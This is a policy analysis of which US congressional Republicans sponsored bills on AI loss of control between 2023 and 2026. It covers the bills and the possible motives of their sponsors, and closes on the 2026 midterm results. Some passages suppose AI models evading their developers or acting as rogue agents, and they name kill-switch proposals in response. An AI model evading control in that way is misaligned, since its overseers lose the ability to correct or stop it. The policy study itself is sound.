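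Todd Young of Indiana did use that language. On September 24, he wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio to ask for formal talks between the National Security Council, AI developers and experts on cyberattacks. *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reports that he warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, electric grids and other infrastructure. An AI acting alone could carry out such an attack, but "AI-enabled" suggests an attacker who uses AI as a tool. Young was also asking for talks, which would commit the White House to much less than a new law would.

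Hawley's disagreement with Trump was mainly about the AI companies. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) cites a Politico report that Hawley's "populist push" had exposed a split with Trump over the president's hands-off approach to AI and the billionaires behind it.

The Senate's Republican leaders were more cautious than Trump. Hawley and Blumenthal had asked them for a vote, but John Thune preferred his own bill with Amy Klobuchar. He hadn't released its details, though aides said it built on an earlier bill about AI innovation and accountability. He said "We'll see" about its chances. Cruz said his committee was working hard on a possible markup but would need agreement from Democrats. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wasn't part of the talks and opposed light regulation. Several people at the Republican senators'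 policy lunch on September 15, the day after Trump's posts, said they hadn't discussed AI regulation in any depth.

Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) describes a quiet split within the administration over whether to rein in AI. In public, however, the administration had mostly pushed against regulation. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reports that 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in March to complain that officials were pressing legislators in Utah and elsewhere to abandon bills on the risks at leading AI labs. They called state action "fully consistent with conservative principles" and mentioned the need to protect young people. The Utah bill died anyway, and its supporters put up billboards attacking Sacks.

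## How many Republicans sponsored these bills, and was the framing the reason?

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers said in September 2026 that they took the risks of AI seriously, but by that fall only seven of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress had sponsored or cosponsored a bill that names loss of control as a danger. Their reasons varied, and the national security argument fits only one or two of the seven well.

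### The bills and the counting rule

The table lists proposals since 2023 that would have the government or AI companies study, test, secure, report on or stop powerful AI because it might endanger the public or the country. It leaves out bills that deal only with deepfakes, children's chatbots, jobs, legal liability, chip exports or foreign governments' use of AI. The nuclear-launch bill is a useful comparison because it concerns human control, although it isn't about frontier models.

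The count includes each Republican once per class, however many of its bills they signed on to, and covers only formally introduced bills. The sponsor lists are current to June 2026 for Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, August for the FRONTIER Act and October 19 for the Kill Switch Act.

| Date | Proposal | Republicans | Covers | Security language | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr. 2023 | Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act | Ken Buck | Neither | Yes | Introduced |
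| July 2023 | AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act | Ted Budd | Misuse only | Yes | Introduced |
| Sept. 2023 | Hawley–Blumenthal framework | Josh Hawley (not counted) | Neither | In part | Never a bill |
| Nov. 2023 | AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | John Thune, Roger Wicker, Shelley Moore Capito, Cynthia Lummis | Neither | Little | Out of committee |
| Apr. 2024 | Future of AI Innovation Act | Four, including Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn | Neither | In part | Out of committee; new version in 2026 |
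| Dec. 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Mitt Romney, Jerry Moran | Misuse only | Yes | Introduced |
| Feb. 2025 | Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act | August Pfluger, Rick Scott | Misuse only | Yes | Passed House |
| June 2025 | Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Darin LaHood | Misuse only | Yes | Introduced |
| Sept. 2025 | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn | Loss of control | In part | Introduced |
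| June 2026 | AI Incident Reporting Act | Nathaniel Moran | Loss of control | Yes | Introduced |
| July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | Nathaniel Moran, Anna Paulina Luna | Loss of control | In part | Introduced |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte, Erin Houchin, Scott Franklin | Loss of control | In part | Introduced |
| July 2026 | Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Bob Latta, Jim Banks | Unclear | Yes | Introduced |
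| Sept. 2026 | Thune–Klobuchar bill | John Thune (not counted) | Unknown | Unknown | Not released |

The seven Republicans who signed on to loss-of-control bills are Hawley and Blackburn in the Senate, and Nathaniel Moran, Luna, Obernolte, Houchin and Franklin in the House. At least six others signed on to misuse-only bills: Romney, Jerry Moran, Budd, LaHood, Pfluger and Scott. This count may have missed others because the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers three of the six, names only each bill's leading sponsors.

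Five more Republicans are borderline. John Kennedy's stalled Senate bill would have required a kill switch, but a bill can require one without naming loss of control as a risk. Buck's bill would have barred federal spending on any autonomous weapon that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, which would stop people from giving up control on purpose rather than stop an AI from taking it. Latta and Banks want to let companies share warnings and jointly delay risky models without breaking antitrust law. Steptoe describes their bill as dealing with "AI security risk", which could mean a thief, a hacker or the model itself. Celeste Maloy had released only an outline. Adding all five would bring the total to twelve, or about 4 percent of the party's members of Congress.

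Two other proposals do not change the count. Blackburn never formally introduced her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, but she is already counted because she had signed Hawley's bill. According to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. That bill deals with liability, and Hawley is already counted.

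The September entry is a little uncertain. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the next week. The article carried a photograph of Amy Klobuchar, so it was probably about the bill she was writing with Thune. They still hadn't released that bill on September 15.

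That bill builds on an earlier one by the same two senators. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024) lists four Republican sponsors. It mainly covered how companies should assess AI used for sensitive purposes such as running critical infrastructure. The Commerce Committee reported it to the full Senate on December 18, 2024, the day before Romney introduced his bill. Young's bill on voluntary standards also reached the Senate calendar and had four Republican sponsors, according to The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*.

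Pfluger's bill, which would require the Department of Homeland Security to report every year on how terrorists might use generative AI, is the only one in the table that passed either chamber. The House approved it on November 19, 2025. Congress seems more willing to request a report on terrorists than to regulate an American company, but three of the four loss-of-control bills date from June and July 2026, just before a summer recess and an election, so they had little chance to advance.

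### What became law

None of the bills in the table became law. Congress did pass some related measures in its defense acts, which authorize the military's programs and are among the few large bills it passes every year.

The act for fiscal year 2025 includes a statement of policy that AI must not weaken the principle that a human has to act before the president's decision to use nuclear weapons is carried out. This gave Buck and his Democratic partners part of what they wanted, but it did not ban spending.

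Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* says the 2026 act includes provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. One requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to plan for systems more advanced than any in use today, including artificial general intelligence. The Pentagon had until April 1, 2026, to create the committee, and a report is due by the end of January 2027.

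The committee could study loss of control, and a military that depends on AI has reason to do so. Beall might reasonably see the committee as progress, since he has been asking the government to prepare for such systems. But it can only advise the Pentagon on the Pentagon's own affairs. It can't test a company's model before release or order anyone to shut one down.

Votes for the defense acts also provide very little evidence of which Republicans cared about AI loss of control. Each act runs to hundreds of sections, and a member who votes for one may be voting for a pay raise for soldiers or a shipyard back home. The House passed its version of the 2027 act on July 22, 2026, one day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, too soon for the hack to have influenced it.

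### More of them wanted to control chips

A Republican who sees AI as a security matter can back export controls on chips without worrying about loss of control. In Steptoe's tracker, seven Republicans lead bills that would tighten controls on advanced chips or the machines that make them: Moolenaar, Banks, Bill Huizenga, Tom Cotton, Brian Mast, Michael Baumgartner and Pete Ricketts. By the same measure, only three lead loss-of-control bills: Hawley, Nathaniel Moran and Obernolte.

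Nobody is on both lists, although Hawley has a broader bill to cut off AI trade and research with China. Chip controls also have support well beyond their sponsors. In January 2026, the Republican-majority House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2. No committee has voted on a loss-of-control bill.

Chip controls don't always pass, however. The Senate put Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over Chinese ones for chips, into its version of the 2026 defense act, but negotiators dropped it from the final text. Both chip controls and the safety bills cost powerful American companies money, but Republicans were more willing to sponsor chip controls, most likely because those are aimed at China.

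### Did the security argument recruit anyone?

If the security framing won Republican sponsors, most of them should be members who work on defense and China, and they should mention enemies or national security when they explain their support. Their interest should also have begun after they heard or read the argument.

Nathaniel Moran is the best example of a sponsor whom the framing may have persuaded. He agreed with Beall at the June 2025 hearing and introduced the first of his two bills exactly a year later, but he explained both bills in terms of accountability and stewardship, not enemies.

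Houchin, who mentioned adversaries but began with the OpenAI hack, is a weaker case.

Only one of the eight Republicans at the June 2025 hearing, Moran, went on to sign a loss-of-control bill, which counts against the theory that the framing was the reason. Neal Dunn, who had asked whether he should worry about his own computer turning on him, later joined Ted Lieu on a bill to increase penalties for financial crimes committed with AI. Moolenaar and LaHood focused on chips and theft instead.

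One sponsor out of eight is still a higher rate than among other House Republicans, but it could easily be luck. There were about 220 House Republicans, and five of them signed loss-of-control bills. If those five had been drawn at random, the chance that at least one would have been at the hearing is

1 − (212 × 211 × 210 × 209 × 208) / (220 × 219 × 218 × 217 × 216) ≈ 0.17.

That is about one in six. Members also choose their committees, so Moran may have been interested in the subject before he heard Beall.

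The bills' texts also give little support to the theory. All four misuse-only bills use security language throughout, but only one of the four loss-of-control bills does. This is partly because a bill about bioweapons would be hard to write without security language. Still, a member who wanted an AI security bill could choose from several that didn't involve loss of control.

The argument may have had effects that don't appear in press releases or the list of sponsors. A staff member who had heard it might have recommended a bill, or a sponsor might have used it to persuade colleagues in private. It may also have made Republicans more willing to give an agency such as the Energy Department or Homeland Security new powers over AI.

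### Distrust of the companies

A simpler explanation for Hawley's sponsorship is that he dislikes large technology companies and wants the government to restrain them. He and Blumenthal published their framework in September 2023, before Gladstone's report and long before *Superintelligence Strategy*. It called for licensing powerful models and letting people sue over harm. Its national security section was mainly about keeping advanced AI and chips away from China and other rivals. The framework didn't mention loss of control.

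Two years later Hawley cosponsored S. 2937, which would let people sue AI companies over harm and is numbered immediately before his bill on risk evaluation. His bill with Murphy is also about liability. Hawley seems to have added loss of control to a case he was already making against the companies. By October 2025 he had "taken a visible role on AI regulation", according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025).

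Blackburn's record is similar. In July 2025 she offered the amendment to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a Republican budget bill. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Her main concerns then were children and the music industry in her state, Tennessee.

Almost every Republican senator refused in that vote to shield AI companies from state laws, but only two later signed the evaluation bill. Some who voted this way probably cared more about their states' rights than about the companies, and others may have voted with the majority once the outcome was clear. Distrust of the companies may be necessary for a Republican like Hawley to sign, but it is far too common in the party to explain why so few did.

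It also doesn't fit the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsors well. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte says regulation must keep pace "without undermining American innovation". He and Franklin sound more interested in giving the industry one set of national rules than in punishing it. Part of the bill's appeal to them may have been its limits on state laws, which Roll Call reported were unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats.

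### Jobs and children

If Republicans sponsored these bills because they worry about jobs and children, we would expect the same people to sponsor bills on those subjects too. Hawley has sponsored one bill that would make companies report layoffs caused by AI and another that would make chatbots check users' ages. Houchin has sponsored two bills on children and chatbots. Obernolte has sponsored one to create a commission on AI's economic effects, though it would study the economy generally, not just jobs.

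But Steptoe's tracker shows at least ten Republicans leading bills to protect children from AI, including Ted Cruz, and of these only Hawley and Houchin are among the seven. Bills to protect children have also been easier to pass. The House approved a package on children's online safety on June 29, 2026, and the only AI law the tracker lists as enacted is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes. A Republican angry about what AI does to children therefore has more promising bills to support than those about a model evading its developer.

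Concern about children may still have first got Hawley, Blackburn and Houchin interested in AI, but all three had other reasons to distrust the companies by the time they signed on to bills about loss of control.

### The "pro-human" campaign

A loose movement of populists and religious conservatives has argued against uncontrolled AI on moral grounds. In May 2025 two evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump that they supported useful AI tools but not autonomous machines that were smarter than people and that nobody could control. That October, Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

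The Institute for Family Studies produced polls and policy work for the movement, and Bannon brought it an audience among Trump's supporters. On September 15, 2026, the day after Trump's "hoax" posts, Bannon spoke at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington. The other speakers included Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Lori Trahan, who promoted the FRONTIER Act.

A defense hawk might accept a superintelligence that was safely under American control, but someone with a religious objection to building a machine to replace people would still oppose it. The religious argument therefore doesn't depend on a hostile state, and beating China to superintelligence wouldn't resolve the objection.

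If this campaign won sponsors, we would expect them to talk about human dignity or God's purposes for people. Hawley did so in September 2025, a few weeks before he introduced his bill. He told the National Conservatism Conference that the AI revolution was advancing transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits, and that this was incompatible with American principles. Nathaniel Moran's talk of stewardship may fit too.

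This explanation deserves more weight than it usually gets. It covers the two Republicans who did the most to put loss of control into bills, and it fits their own words better than the security explanation does. It explains the FRONTIER Act's sponsors much less well, since their public reasons were practical. The timing is also a problem for Hawley, who had proposed licensing AI well before Bannon's campaign took shape and may be one of the movement's leaders rather than someone it persuaded.

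### What the incidents changed

Most of these Republicans acted before OpenAI disclosed the hack on July 21, 2026, so that incident can't be why they first got involved. Hawley, Blackburn and Nathaniel Moran had already signed on to a loss-of-control bill. Obernolte had released his draft in June, and in 2025 he had led the House version of a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Houchin, Franklin and Luna might have signed on because of the hack, but only Houchin mentioned it in her statement.

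The Kill Switch Act is a better test because members signed on over several months. The House record lists eleven cosponsors who joined after the day Lieu and Moran introduced it, ten Democrats and one Republican, Luna of Florida.

The House was almost evenly divided at the time. If Republicans and Democrats had been equally likely to sign, the chance of getting no more than one Republican among eleven would have been

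(1 + 11) / 2¹¹ = 12 / 2048,

or about 0.6 percent. The assumption is too simple, since Lieu belongs to the Democratic leadership and presumably found it easier to recruit his own colleagues. Six of the ten Democrats signed on a single day, October 1, which suggests that somebody was collecting names. But the hack was frightening enough to give Republicans a reason to sign, and almost none did.

Trump may have been part of the cause. The other six in the group of seven had signed before he called the danger a hoax on September 14. Luna signed the next day, which took some independence, but we can't infer her reason from the date. On September 15 the "Pro-Human" assembly was meeting across town, the warnings from AI company employees were about a week old, and Lieu was publicly asking members to support the bill.

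Incidents may affect Congress more slowly than this. Solender notes that the parties usually start cooperating again after a crisis, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws that followed the pandemic and the January 6 attack. Some of those laws took more than a year. The hack was also a smaller crisis, because it hurt few people outside the industry.

The incidents changed how sponsors argued. Hawley, for example, shifted his argument from Big Tech to rogue agents. The incidents gave existing sponsors better evidence, even if they brought in few new sponsors.

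### Did they have less to lose?

A Republican who is leaving Congress, or can't lose an election, risks less by opposing the president or the industry. Romney, for example, introduced his bill two weeks before he retired. Buck resigned from the House in 2024, less than a year after signing on to the nuclear-launch bill. But neither of them signed on to a bill on loss of control in the full sense.

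The seven Republicans who sponsored these bills were mostly staying in politics. Hawley had won a new six-year term in 2024, which gave him time to recover from any damage. Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee when she joined his bill, so she had reason both to please voters and to avoid annoying Trump. Thom Tillis, who was retiring and had contradicted Trump, sponsored none of them.

Safe seats explain even less. Most House Republicans represent districts that a Democrat has little hope of winning, and very few of them sponsored these bills. A safe seat may make it easier for a member to act on a conviction they already hold.

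### Seven people and six explanations

These six explanations overlap too much to separate with only seven Republicans. If each explanation either applies to a member or doesn't, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, and seven members can represent at most seven of them. Hawley alone combines distrust of the companies, fear for jobs and children, religious language and a secure term in office. Comparing him with the others can't show which of these were necessary for his sponsorship.

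Members' stated reasons are useful but not conclusive, because a press release gives the reason a politician thinks will sound best. Moran may have had Beall's warnings in mind but chosen a word his voters would like better. A member who talks about China may have signed on to a bill because a friend asked.

Beall and his colleagues presumably spent more time with offices that had already shown some interest, so even a strong link between meetings and signatures wouldn't prove that the meetings caused the signatures. A better test would compare pairs of similar Republicans, only one of whom had heard the security argument by a certain date, and check who signed later. Advocacy groups such as the Center for AI Policy counted their meetings with congressional offices, so the records for a rough version of this test probably exist. But with so few Republican signatures, even a careful study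 might be inconclusive.

The likeliest explanation differs by bill. Distrust of the companies and a moral objection to replacing people explain Hawley's support fairly well, and Blackburn's interest in children and artists explains much of hers. The hearing may well have influenced Moran, but he also had his own reasons. Obernolte and Franklin wanted national rules that wouldn't burden the industry too much, and Houchin was at least partly reacting to the hack. Luna's reasons are unclear. It is hard to find any of them who clearly would not have signed without the security framing.

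### The Democrats take over

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. They flipped seven Republican Senate seats to reach at least 54 and were on course for about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*. Every bill in the table that is still pending expires when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

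Democrats will then chair the committees and control the floor, so a loss-of-control bill will no longer need a Republican sponsor to get a hearing or pass the House. Solender reported in September that Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if his party won the House. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has her own framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

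The Senate still requires 60 votes to end debate on most bills, so even if every Democrat agreed, supporters would need at least six Republicans. Hawley and Blackburn were the only Republican senators who had signed on to a loss-of-control bill.

Trump is a bigger obstacle. To override a veto, each chamber needs two-thirds of the members voting. If everyone votes and no Democrat defects, that means about 13 Republicans in the Senate and 35 in the House:

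67 − 54 = 13 and 290 − 255 = 35.

Only five House Republicans had signed on to a loss-of-control bill. Persuading Trump to sign one into law, or to accept it as part of a defense act he wanted, would probably be easier than finding thirty more Republican sponsors in the House.

Democratic control could also make Republicans harder to recruit. Cantwell doesn't want a weak federal law to override stronger state ones, but Obernolte's side of the Republican Party may value that override more than anything else in the FRONTIER Act. Removing it may please safety advocates but lose some of the few Republicans who had already signed on. Advocates have spent three years trying to make loss of control sound like a Republican concern, but from January Democrats will be the lead sponsors of most of the bills.
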